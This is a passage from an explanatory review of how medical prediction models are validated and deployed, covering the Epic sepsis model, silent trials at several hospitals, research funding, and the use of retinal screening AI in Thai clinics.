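Legal liability may also keep models from being deployed, but its effect is harder to assess. Once a model moves from research to a ward, a wrong alert can contribute to an injury and a lawsuit. Duke's team worked with regulatory officials to make sure that Sepsis Watch counted as decision support and not as a diagnostic device, and a senior doctor had to confirm each case before the system listed the patient for treatment. Such precautions take time. Wisconsin's cost analysis doesn't include legal risk, and it is unclear how many projects stop because of it.

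### Should most models fail?

A low rate of deployment need not be wasteful. Harris and colleagues compare a model tested only on stored records to a drug candidate in the laboratory. A model's AUROC, like a molecule's binding strength, does not show whether patients will benefit. In their scheme, phase 1 checks that the model runs safely and reliably in the hospital, phase 2 tests whether it improves the decisions of perhaps five to ten clinicians, and phase 3 measures patients' outcomes at several centres. They use the comparison to show how much work remains, but it also supports a defence of low deployment. Chemists make far more molecules than are ever given to patients, and a field that deployed most of its models would be trying too few ideas or letting bad ones through.

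This defence depends on early work being cheap in total as well as per model. Suppose developing a model costs a tenth of what Wisconsin spent on integration, or about $36,000, and one model in 50 goes live. The field would spend $1.8 million on development for every $356,000 on integration, about five times as much. This could still be worthwhile if the 50 models were used to test different ideas, but building a tenth model to predict death from the same database adds very little.

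The early test also has to identify the better candidates, as a laboratory test does for drugs. *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage* (2025) found that studies using MIMIC commonly predict events during a hospital stay from the diagnosis codes for that stay. Hospitals finalise those codes after discharge, so the codes partly reveal the outcome, and the model could not make the same prediction for a patient still in hospital. An AUROC obtained this way is a poor guide to which models to test on current patients.

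We would need to know why projects stop to tell healthy attrition from neglect. A team that tries an alert and finds that nurses cannot act on it has learned something, especially if it publishes the result, unlike a team that moves on because its paper is out. Projects are cheapest to stop before development. *Estimate the hidden deployment cost of predictive models to improve patient care* (Morse, Bagley and Shah, 2020) proposes three criteria for estimating deployment costs early, so that a team can drop a project no hospital could afford.

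The Duke Institute for Health Innovation is one of the few organisations that have published a record of what became of their projects. A palliative care project and a triage tool for heart attack patients, both from 2017, became part of the hospitals' operations, while a diabetes project from 2016 ended as a proof of concept (DIHI, 2020). The record gives no reasons for these outcomes. The institute also works inside a health system, so its success rate would be a poor guide to that of teams that work from public data.

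In intensive care, the lack of follow-up looks more like neglect. Among the studies that predicted death, 103 had reached external validation, the stage when a drug company would choose which candidates to take forward, yet the review found no live test of such a model. Some of the 103 were surely too inaccurate to continue and others may have been too recent, but those reasons probably don't account for all of them.

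### Grants that start from an existing model

Some funders now pay for the later stages. In June 2026 the NIH published a call for proposals, *Model-to-Clinic (M2C) for Precision Medicine with AI*, that accepts only teams with a working prototype that combines medical images with other patient data. The team must already have tested the prototype, though a test at one site or on old records is enough. In the first phase, teams prepare the tool for use at several sites, with up to $450,000 a year in direct costs. Teams that meet their milestones and get the NIH's approval then put the tool into clinical use and study it prospectively, with a limit of $1 million. The two phases together can last no more than five years. Teams also have to show how the tool could stay in use after the grant ends, so they have to think about maintenance early.

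The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), a smaller US health research agency, has issued a funding call that excludes development. The NIH still funds development through a companion to its call, which supports partnerships between universities and companies to build new models and does not require them to validate those models clinically within the grant.

The sums are also small. The NIH plans six to eight Model-to-Clinic awards, with the earliest projects starting in July 2027. Even if the $1 million limit applies to each year, eight awards would total at most $8 million a year in direct costs, while Le and colleagues put the NIH's total AI funding in 2023 at $2.3 billion. The call also rules out large confirmatory trials as a project's main work, so a team whose tool does well will need other funding to test whether patients benefit.

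## Tests on data from other hospitals

The NIH's Model-to-Clinic call accepts prototypes that their makers have tested at only one site. Results from a single site usually overstate how well a model will perform elsewhere. The model may have learned chance patterns in its training data, its inputs may give away the answer, it may rely on signs of the hospital rather than the disease, or the next hospital may treat different patients. Running the finished model on another hospital's records reveals some of these problems, but not all.

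### Why a development figure comes out too high

Overfitting means fitting a model to chance patterns. If a team has 50 patients who deteriorated and 300 possible inputs, some inputs will separate those 50 from everyone else by chance, and the model will rely on them. Testing on held-back patients reveals most of this, unless the team uses those patients more than once. Suppose it builds 20 versions of a model, each with a true AUROC of 0.75, and tests them all on the same 1,000 patients, 50 of whom deteriorate. With so few events, a measured AUROC is typically off by about 0.04. If the errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 0.83, and the team would publish that one. Versions tested on the same patients share much of their error, so the best score is inflated by less than this, but none of the inflation will carry over to another hospital.

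The answer can leak into a model's inputs in obvious ways, as in the MIMIC models that used diagnosis codes finalised after discharge. In a model for sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs, it can also leak through the doctor's actions. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test and antibiotics. Once these orders enter the record, the model's score rises, and two hours later the patient meets the formal definition of sepsis. The model appears to have given two hours' warning, but the doctor already suspected sepsis. As University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) points out, such data can make a model look very accurate even when they reach the record too late to speed up treatment. Testing the model on a second hospital's records won't reveal this fault, because doctors there order the same tests for the same reasons.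 To find it, testers have to discard every prediction made after the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis.

A shortcut is a signal that is associated with a disease in one place but not in another. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gave the classic demonstration in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*. They trained neural networks on chest X-rays from the NIH's hospital and from Mount Sinai in New York, then tested them on held-back films from both places and on films from Indiana. A network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.93 on their films and 0.82 on Indiana's. About 34% of the Mount Sinai films showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH films, and a network could identify which of the two hospitals a film came from more than 99.9% of the time. Ranking every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film,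 using no other information, gave an AUROC of 0.86. Recognising the hospital could therefore greatly improve a network's results on films from those two hospitals, but it was no help in Indiana. External results were significantly worse in only three of the five comparisons the team made.

Researchers repeated these mistakes during the COVID-19 pandemic. The early 2021 update of *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) covered 232 models and rated every one at high or unclear risk of bias, often because of overfitting or because the comparison patients were unlike those a doctor would need to distinguish from COVID-19 patients. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) examined 62 studies of models that read chest X-rays or CT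 scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some teams had compared adults who had COVID-19 with a public collection of X-rays from children aged one to five. A network can do very well on such data by telling adults from children. A model at high risk of bias may still work, but its published performance can't be trusted.

Even a model with none of these faults can do worse elsewhere because the patients differ. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (Huang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a setting by the distribution of its inputs, P(X), and by how the diagnosis depends on them, P(Y|X). A new scanner changes P(X). A change in diagnostic criteria, or in patients' other illnesses, changes P(Y|X), so the same scan implies a different probability of diagnosis. The disease may also be more or less common.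 In the Alzheimer's research that the paper reviews, most attempts to make models work across settings dealt with differences in equipment and, less often, between sites. Few dealt with differences in populations or in how clinics work.

The hypothetical ward alert, with its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, was right less often on a ward where fewer patients deteriorated, and the same thing happens between hospitals. Where 20% of patients have the disease, a model with those figures has a positive predictive value of 67%. Where 2% have it, the value is 14%. For sensitivity *s*, specificity *c* and prevalence *p*,

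positive predictive value = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)).

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A positive result from this model multiplies the odds of disease by *s* ÷ (1 − *c*), which is 8. Odds of 1 to 4 become 2 to 1, while odds of 1 to 49 become only 8 to 49. Patil, Jha and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Decision-Making* that some diagnostic studies rely on curated datasets in which the disease is unusually common. A clinic that relies on such a study could find that its alerts are right far less often than it expected.

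The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a recent sepsis model on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system in Massachusetts. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. In about two-thirds of the visits, the emergency department sent the patient home, and a model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle below someone with pneumonia. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants the model for its wards.

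### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018 the health-record software company Epic released a model that scores every adult inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a penalised logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs and shrinks the weights to limit overfitting. Epic built and tested it on 405,000 patient encounters and reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Hundreds of US hospitals had the model before a thorough independent test was published.

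Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, and calibration was poor. At a score of 6 or more, a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%) but missed 1,709 (67%) of the sepsis cases. Only 843 of the flagged hospitalisations involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

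Most of the 843 correct alerts would have added little, because clinicians had promptly given antibiotics to 660 of those patients. Clinicians had not promptly treated the other 183, who made up 7% of all patients with sepsis and one in 38 of the patients the model flagged.

Part of the gap between Epic's figure and Michigan's comes from different definitions of sepsis. According to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The fall to 0.63 therefore reflects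 both the model's move to a new hospital and a harder, more useful prediction task.

Epic disputed the findings. According to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said in a statement that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning that hospitals carry out before they go live. Epic said the threshold suited a rapid-response team screening broadly, and a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the ward. It added that in live use the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

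A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, so the complaint about the threshold is partly fair. But the model would then miss more than 67% of cases, and its AUROC of 0.63 does not depend on the threshold.

A second Michigan study, of about 77,000 adults, tested for leakage. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the model ranked patients correctly 62% of the time on data from before they met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. According to Dutta and colleagues, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, when the researchers removed every prediction made after treatment had begun. Jenna Wiens, who led the work, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' belief that a patient might have sepsis.

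Epic answered that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes with the model. Epic (2019) had already reported that Lee Health in Florida had cut mortality by 20% since 2015 by treating sepsis sooner. But the alert there came with a treatment protocol and a checklist, either of which could save lives even if the model was mediocre. The 20% drop was also measured from 2015, three years before the model's general release.

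The Epic sepsis model did poorly at some other hospitals too, not only at Michigan. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, perhaps because sepsis is harder to detect in people who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the results for each hospital. The AUROCs were 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where about 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the one where 4% did.

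Patel and colleagues pooled these nine results with the two from Michigan and got 0.65, well short of Epic's range. They did the same for the company's other models, and the shortfall varied a lot. A model meant to identify patients near the end of life fell from 0.89 to 0.76, and one that predicts missed appointments fell from 0.77 to 0.62. But Epic's deterioration index, which predicts transfer to intensive care or death, did nearly as well on average elsewhere, at 0.79 against the 0.80 that Epic reported. Its results still ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 between sites, though the lowest figure came from a study of only 500 patients with COVID-19.

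### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and lets each hospital retrain it on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, using 227,091 encounters at four US health systems that had each retrained it locally. Because the score has no fixed meaning, they found the threshold at each site that caught 60% of sepsis cases.

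| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Georgia | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version outperformed the original at every site, where the original had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. To check for leakage, one analysis counted only the time before clinicians ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and the new version's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. But a hospital with patients like Michigan's would miss far more than 40% of its sepsis cases if it used Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis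 was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

The 60% sensitivity at Michigan was calculated without 30% of the sepsis cases there. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who became septic within that hour without one. Counting these patients as missed would lower sensitivity to about 42%, although an alert might have come too late to help many of them.

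At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained copy of the model without showing clinicians the scores and judged it against three definitions of sepsis. Among the same patients, 5,832 cases met the Sepsis-3 definition, 3,881 met a CDC surveillance definition and 2,366 met a definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The AUROCs were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94, respectively, and a vendor could truthfully quote any of them. Even against Sepsis-3, the definition on which the hospital had trained the model, only 11% of alerts were correct at a threshold that balanced sensitivity and specificity. The researchers conclude that the model performed no worse before treatment. This is true when the data are cut off at the first culture or antibiotic order, but the Sepsis-3 AUROC dropped to 0.75 when they were cut off at the first lactate order.

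The evaluation method can affect a model's measured performance more than the choice of hospital does. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They first reduced each stay to a single score, as most studies do. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for each true one. Then, for each hour of a stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed in the next eight. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one.

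The usual method overstates the model's performance because it ignores false alarms that sounded days before a patient became septic. Patients without sepsis also stayed a median of under five hours, so the model had little time to misclassify them. Tuttle and colleagues' second figure, by contrast, comes from a strict test. The four-system study and Dutta and colleagues also scored individual predictions, but got AUROCs of 0.75 or more over horizons of 8 to 12 hours. Local training may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour of the stay, so the model got no credit for correctly scoring new arrivals as higher risk than patients on their fifth day. The hourly count is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to answer a page, because she hears every alert, not just the one with the highest score.

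Hospitals have been slow to change what they run in response to better evidence. Wong, Currey and colleagues report that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### One test elsewhere or repeated tests at home

The obvious lesson of the Epic case, which Patil and colleagues draw, is that nobody should use a model until independent researchers have tested it on other hospitals' patients. Singh has called for more regulation and for open-source models that outsiders can test easily. Testing the Epic model this way first would have taken little work, since one team needed only one hospital's existing records to find out what hundreds of buyers didn't know.

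Other researchers think this expects the wrong thing of an outside test. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that passing a test in one place at one time never makes a model permanently "validated", because patients differ between hospitals, hospitals measure the same things differently, and both change over time. In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023), Youssef, Pencina and colleagues go further and call for each hospital to test a model on its own patients before using it and to repeat the test at intervals.

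The sepsis results mostly support them. A hospital with patients like Michigan's would have been badly misinformed if it had read only the MetroHealth figures. Local training makes the problem worse, since the copy running at Emory has different parameters from the one at Michigan. Once every buyer retrains the model, outsiders have no single version to test.

But many hospitals can't do this work alone. The Mass General Brigham system includes two small rural hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases by the Sepsis-3 definition in five and a half months. At that rate, each would need most of a year to collect the 100 events that the usual rule of thumb requires. By the Medicare-based definition, they had only 19 cases together, so each would need about five years. Testing also requires analysts, and small hospitals seldom employ them. And a hospital that tests a leaky model on its own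 records will reproduce the leak and get the same inflated result.

An outside test is much better at ruling a model out than at ruling it in. An AUROC of 0.63 at a large teaching hospital was reason enough for other buyers to stop until they had checked their own figures. An AUROC of 0.92 in Ohio is a reason to try the model elsewhere, but it doesn't show which threshold to use. Without external validation, each hospital would have to discover a bad model separately and at its own expense, and those least able to test would find out last. How often a hospital should repeat its own test depends on how fast the model's performance changes.

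### What past records leave out

Even a careful test on another hospital's records depends on the decisions made by that hospital's doctors. Sepsis-3 counts patients as septic only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If every doctor missed a case, it isn't recorded as sepsis, and a model's correct alert counts as a false alarm. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Because of it, alerts for the patients who would benefit most are not counted as correct. Early treatment can also make a correct prediction look wrong, as it can with a live alert.

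The recorded time of onset is also a poor guide to when patients need treatment. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians at three medical centres read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the 2026 evaluation, the median correct alert came less than seven hours before that point at two of the four health systems (4.2 hours at MetroHealth and 1.9 at Emory). Eight written cases are a small sample, and clinicians suspect sepsis more easily when a questionnaire is about sepsis. Even so, an alert counted as early in a validation study may arrive after a good clinician would have started treatment.

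Old records also cannot show what staff would have done with an alert. Dutta and colleagues found only one study suggesting better outcomes with Epic's model. It compared deaths before and after a hospital introduced the alert and used billing codes to identify sepsis, so staff could have lowered the recorded death rate by recognising more mild cases, without saving anyone. Epic's argument about the 183 patients at Michigan has the same problem. The model flagged them, but it also flagged 6,788 other hospitalisations, and the records cannot show whether a busy team would have reached those 183 patients any sooner.

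## Silent trials: running on live patients with the output hidden

In a silent trial, a model uses whatever data the computer system holds at that moment, not records that staff have since completed and corrected. Because clinicians do not see the output, wrong predictions cannot affect anyone's care.

### A year of hidden predictions in Michigan

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Ötles, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes a silent trial that ran for almost a year at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model estimated each inpatient's daily risk of catching *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals.

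The team first had to connect the model to live data. The research database used for training received hospital records between a day and a week late, so the team built a second feed with a delay of under eight hours. They kept the model fixed, because results from a model that changes midway don't describe any one version. Each day the software scored the eligible patients and stored the scores on a secure server that only the researchers could access. They later compared the scores with the true outcomes, which came from laboratory stool tests. After this comparison, a team has to decide whether to go ahead with the model, repair it or stop.

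The model's AUROC was 0.767 over 26,864 hospital stays, slightly below the 0.778 it had on the previous year's records. To find out why, the researchers later extracted the same patients' data from the research database and ran the model again. This time the AUROC was 0.783. The gap therefore splits into two parts:

0.778 − 0.767 = (0.778 − 0.783) + (0.783 − 0.767) = −0.005 + 0.016.

The first part is the effect of a year's changes in patients and care, which did not worsen the ranking. The second is the effect of the live feed. Differences this small could easily be due to chance, but they suggest that the data feed was the main problem. Medication histories seemed to matter most. In the first half of the trial, replacing the live medication histories with those from the database raised the AUROC from 0.769 to 0.787. The live system also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days.

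The change in AUROC understates the effect staff would have noticed. Positive predictive value fell from 3.6% to 2.6%, so staff would have had to check about 38 flagged patients to find one infection, up from 28. Calibration also worsened, mostly because of changes over the year rather than the data feed.

### The kidney model that flagged everyone

A much larger failure occurred at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage of urine, which can resolve on its own or need surgery. To find out which, doctors repeat ultrasound scans for years and sometimes order tests that involve a catheter and a radioactive tracer. In *The silent trial*, Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict from an ultrasound scan which kidneys would need surgery.

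| Test data | Version of the model | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back fifth of the original data | Original | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | Original | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| First silent trial | Age and side added, images re-saved as JPEGs | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial | As above, retrained with data from the first trial | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

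In the first silent trial, between August and December 2020, the model flagged all 523 kidneys. Its AUROC was 0.50 with no margin of error, which suggests that it gave practically the same score to every kidney.

The team first suspected that differences between the patients were to blame. The new patients were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model barely helped. The researchers then looked at the image files. The original images were JPEGs, a compressed format, and the new ones were PNGs, some of them unprocessed. Cropping and normalising the new images in the same way as the originals did not solve the problem. Saving the processed images as JPEGs and reloading them raised the AUROC to 0.85, or 0.84 without age and side.

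The held-back test could not have revealed this fault, because its images came from the same collection as the training images. A test on another hospital's scans might have missed it too, because researchers usually convert old scans to one format before using them. If that format had been JPEG, the model would probably have done well. The kidney model is a clear counterexample to the suggestion by Ötles and colleagues that image-based models face little of this problem because their data change little between development and use.

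Without a silent trial, the software would have marked every infant in the clinic as likely to need surgery. Doctors would probably have noticed that quickly, but a fault that cut the AUROC to 0.75 would have been much harder to spot.

The recovery is less certain than it looks in the table. The 0.85 comes from the same patients the team used to find the fix, so the 0.91 from new patients is better evidence. But the new patients were probably easier to classify. Swelling was severe (a diameter above 14 mm) in 83% of their obstructed kidneys, compared with 66% in the first trial. The second trial's 75 obstructed scans also came from only 28 children. The 100% sensitivity that Kwong and colleagues report in girls is based on six scans. With a specificity of 54%, only about one in five of the kidneys the model flagged needed surgery.

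### Models that held up and models that slipped

Performance held up better in Amsterdam. Emergency doctors there order many blood cultures, which test for bacteria in the blood, and most come back negative. *Diagnostic stewardship for blood cultures in the emergency department* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built to identify patients who could safely skip the test. Its AUROC was 0.81 on held-back patients and between 0.75 and 0.80 at three other hospitals. When the model ran in the live record system with its output hidden, its AUROC was 0.76 among the first 590 patients.

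Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, extended the silent trial to a year and 3,035 visits. The average AUROC was 0.78, and no month fell outside the range the team expected from ordinary variation. This was reassuring because 328 of the visits involved COVID-19 and the training data had included no such patients. But only about 34 patients a month had a positive culture, so each monthly AUROC was typically off by about 0.05 and a moderate decline could have gone unnoticed. The team also judged the model by its last prediction before the patient left the department, whereas a doctor deciding whether to order a culture would see an earlier one, based on fewer results. The group then planned a randomised trial and published the protocol as *Appropriate use of blood cultures in the emergency department through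 machine learning* (van der Zaag, Bhagirath and colleagues, 2024).

A silent trial in London reversed the results from past records. In *Development of a machine learning model*, Hunter, Vaidya and colleagues (2026) set out to forecast how many intensive care beds a hospital group would need after planned surgery. They built a simple model from routine data and a fuller one that added booking and pre-assessment forms, then compared both with the existing booking system. The table gives the typical error, in beds, of day-ahead forecasts at the largest surgical site.

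| Forecast | Past records | Silent trial |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| Fuller model | 0.98 | 1.37 |
| Existing booking system | 0.96 | 1.64 |

The booking system was the most accurate on past records and the simple model the least, so a team with only those figures would have dropped the project. The order reversed in live use. The forms were 85–95% complete in the past records but only 45–55% complete in the live data, because staff had not yet filled them in. At another of the three sites, the booking system was still the most accurate in live use, so the hospital group has no reason to replace it there. The three-week trial was too short to calculate a margin of error for these forecasts, so the drop in form completion is stronger evidence than the change in ranking.

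Systems built on large language models can also perform worse in silent trials than on past data. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested one that reads cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. They used F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is low if either sensitivity or positive predictive value is poor. F1 was 0.92 for current side effects in 263 past notes. In a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes, it was 0.72 for current side effects and 0.79 for past ones. The silent-trial scores combine several kinds of judgement, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

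Gallifant and colleagues attribute the drop to newer note templates and a wider range of cases. The small development set may also have contributed, since they had refined the system's instructions on just 26 notes, all from patients with the same side effect.

### What most silent trials measure

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues (*Nature Health*, February 2026), included 75 of 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. The great majority of the 75 reported technical measures such as AUROC and positive predictive value. In far fewer, researchers checked the output against the true clinical state of patients at the site, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. Few of the articles included much about the people who would use the model.

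A silent trial without such a check can still be useful, but it answers a narrower question. Bramley, Sharman and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, ran commercial software silently on 13,802 chest X-rays in Greater Manchester. The software looks for 124 findings, and each hospital has to choose which ones should move an X-ray up the queue. A radiology department can use the results to plan its work, because they show that a list of 41 findings would have prioritised 38% of the X-rays and a list of 32 would have prioritised 22%.

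But nobody checked which of these patients had lung cancer. The team assumed that 1% did. They used 1,282 older X-rays of patients with confirmed cancer to calculate that the shorter list had a sensitivity of 96%. Radiologists had already reported an abnormality on all of those older X-rays, so the 96% does not cover cancers that radiologists overlook.

Some teams have looked beyond technical measures. Kwong and colleagues surveyed 44 families and found that 68% supported using AI in their care. For 77%, the most important thing to know was whether their child would need surgery, which the model predicts. In *Surfacing best practices for AI software development and integration in healthcare*, Sendak, Vidal and colleagues (2023) report that a silent trial at St Michael's Hospital in Toronto led a team to adapt its deterioration alert to a high-sensitivity version of the troponin blood test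 for heart damage.

An international group called Project CANAIRI is writing guidance on how to run silent trials. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduced the project and argued that a silent trial should also help a hospital choose alert thresholds, check fairness among its own patients and test how the model fits into daily work. No formal guidelines existed in February 2026, when Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* reported on the review. Melissa McCradden, who leads the project, said there she would like silent trials to become a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine.

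### Should silent trials be mandatory?

An obvious objection to silent trials is that they delay deployment. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence*, which covers hospital models that predict deterioration, found that silent trials lasted from half a month to ten months, with an average of 4.4. The time needed depends mainly on how common the event is. Amsterdam's model would have reached 100 positive cultures in about three months, while Michigan's needed more than six to reach 100 infections. If an alert would help two or three patients in every 1,000, a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month would miss the chance to help about ten people during a four-month trial. But this is true only if the alert works, and the first version of the kidney model would have helped nobody. It would make more sense to require a minimum number of events than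 a set number of months.

A hospital needs the live data feed for deployment anyway, which reduces the added cost of a silent trial. But if the model fails, much of the money spent on the feed is lost. Establishing the true outcomes can also be expensive, because although laboratory results arrive automatically, experts have to read scans and notes. Bramley and colleagues assumed a cancer rate partly to avoid that work.

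Researchers seldom ask patients for consent to a silent trial. Ethics boards in Boston waived consent for Gallifant and colleagues' trial because the risk was minimal and care did not change. In Amsterdam the ethics committee waived its review, and the Manchester trial did not need formal ethical approval because it counted as a service evaluation. US rules are somewhat stricter. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, silent trials usually qualify for a faster ethics review, but the board must decide whether the software is a medical device. Asking every patient would be slow, and those who refused might differ from the rest. Still, about a third of the families in Toronto did not support the use of AI, so hospitals should at least tell patients that a trial is under way.

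A harder objection is that researchers may have had a duty to warn someone if the software correctly predicted a cardiac arrest, the prediction stayed on a server, and the patient died. But they could not have known that this alert was correct. About 97% of the Michigan model's alerts were false, and acting on all of them would amount to deploying an untested model. If researchers open the scores only after the outcomes are known, nobody sees them in time to act.

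This defence is weaker for scans. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked may still be treatable weeks later, when the researchers examine the results. The Manchester team anonymised its data before analysis, which would have made it difficult to trace such a patient. A better plan would have a clinician outside the trial review serious disagreements between the software and the radiologist while there is still time to treat the patient.

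None of these objections seems strong enough to justify skipping the trial, given how easily the Toronto team fixed a fault that had made its model useless. But a mandate would achieve little until guidance exists, because a hospital could comply by running a model for three weeks and reporting an AUROC, without checking whether the data arrived on time or the alerts were correct.

Even a thorough silent trial does not show how clinicians would respond to the model. Hiding the output prevents the model from changing the outcomes that researchers use to judge it, but it also means that nobody learns whether a nurse would answer the page, ignore it or trust it too much. *High Time for Pathology AI* likewise points out that a silent trial of software that reads tissue samples can measure its accuracy and speed on new cases, but cannot directly show that pathologists would have less work or report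 sooner.

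## Observation of systems in use

Once clinicians can see a model's output, researchers can watch how they use it, record what goes wrong and compare patients' outcomes before and after the model's introduction. Researchers have explained several failures well through fieldwork. Before-and-after studies are weaker evidence that a model saved lives, because most lack a comparison group from the same period.

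### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina and eventually cause blindness. Thailand's health ministry wanted to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year, but the country had only about 200 retinal specialists for 4.5 million patients. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, who usually took a week or two to reply. Most nurses could tell that a retina looked abnormal but could not judge how severe the disease was.

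Google had built a deep-learning system that graded retinal photographs with more than 90% accuracy and could return a result within ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied its use in 11 clinics. Over eight months they watched nurses do screenings and interviewed them about the work.

The system rejected any photograph below a set quality as a precaution, because a blurred image can hide disease. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Some nurses lost time retaking or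 editing photographs. The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only ten in the first two hours.

On a national scale, the rejections could easily have taken up more of specialists' time, which the software was meant to save. Meeting the ministry's target would require 2.7 million screenings a year. If one patient in five needed a specialist appointment because of a rejected photograph, that would add roughly 540,000 appointments a year, or 2,700 for each specialist.

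*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) reports that the researchers changed the procedure during the study so that eye specialists reviewed images the model rejected, alongside the patient's records, before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients a needless journey without changing the model, although specialists still had to read those images.

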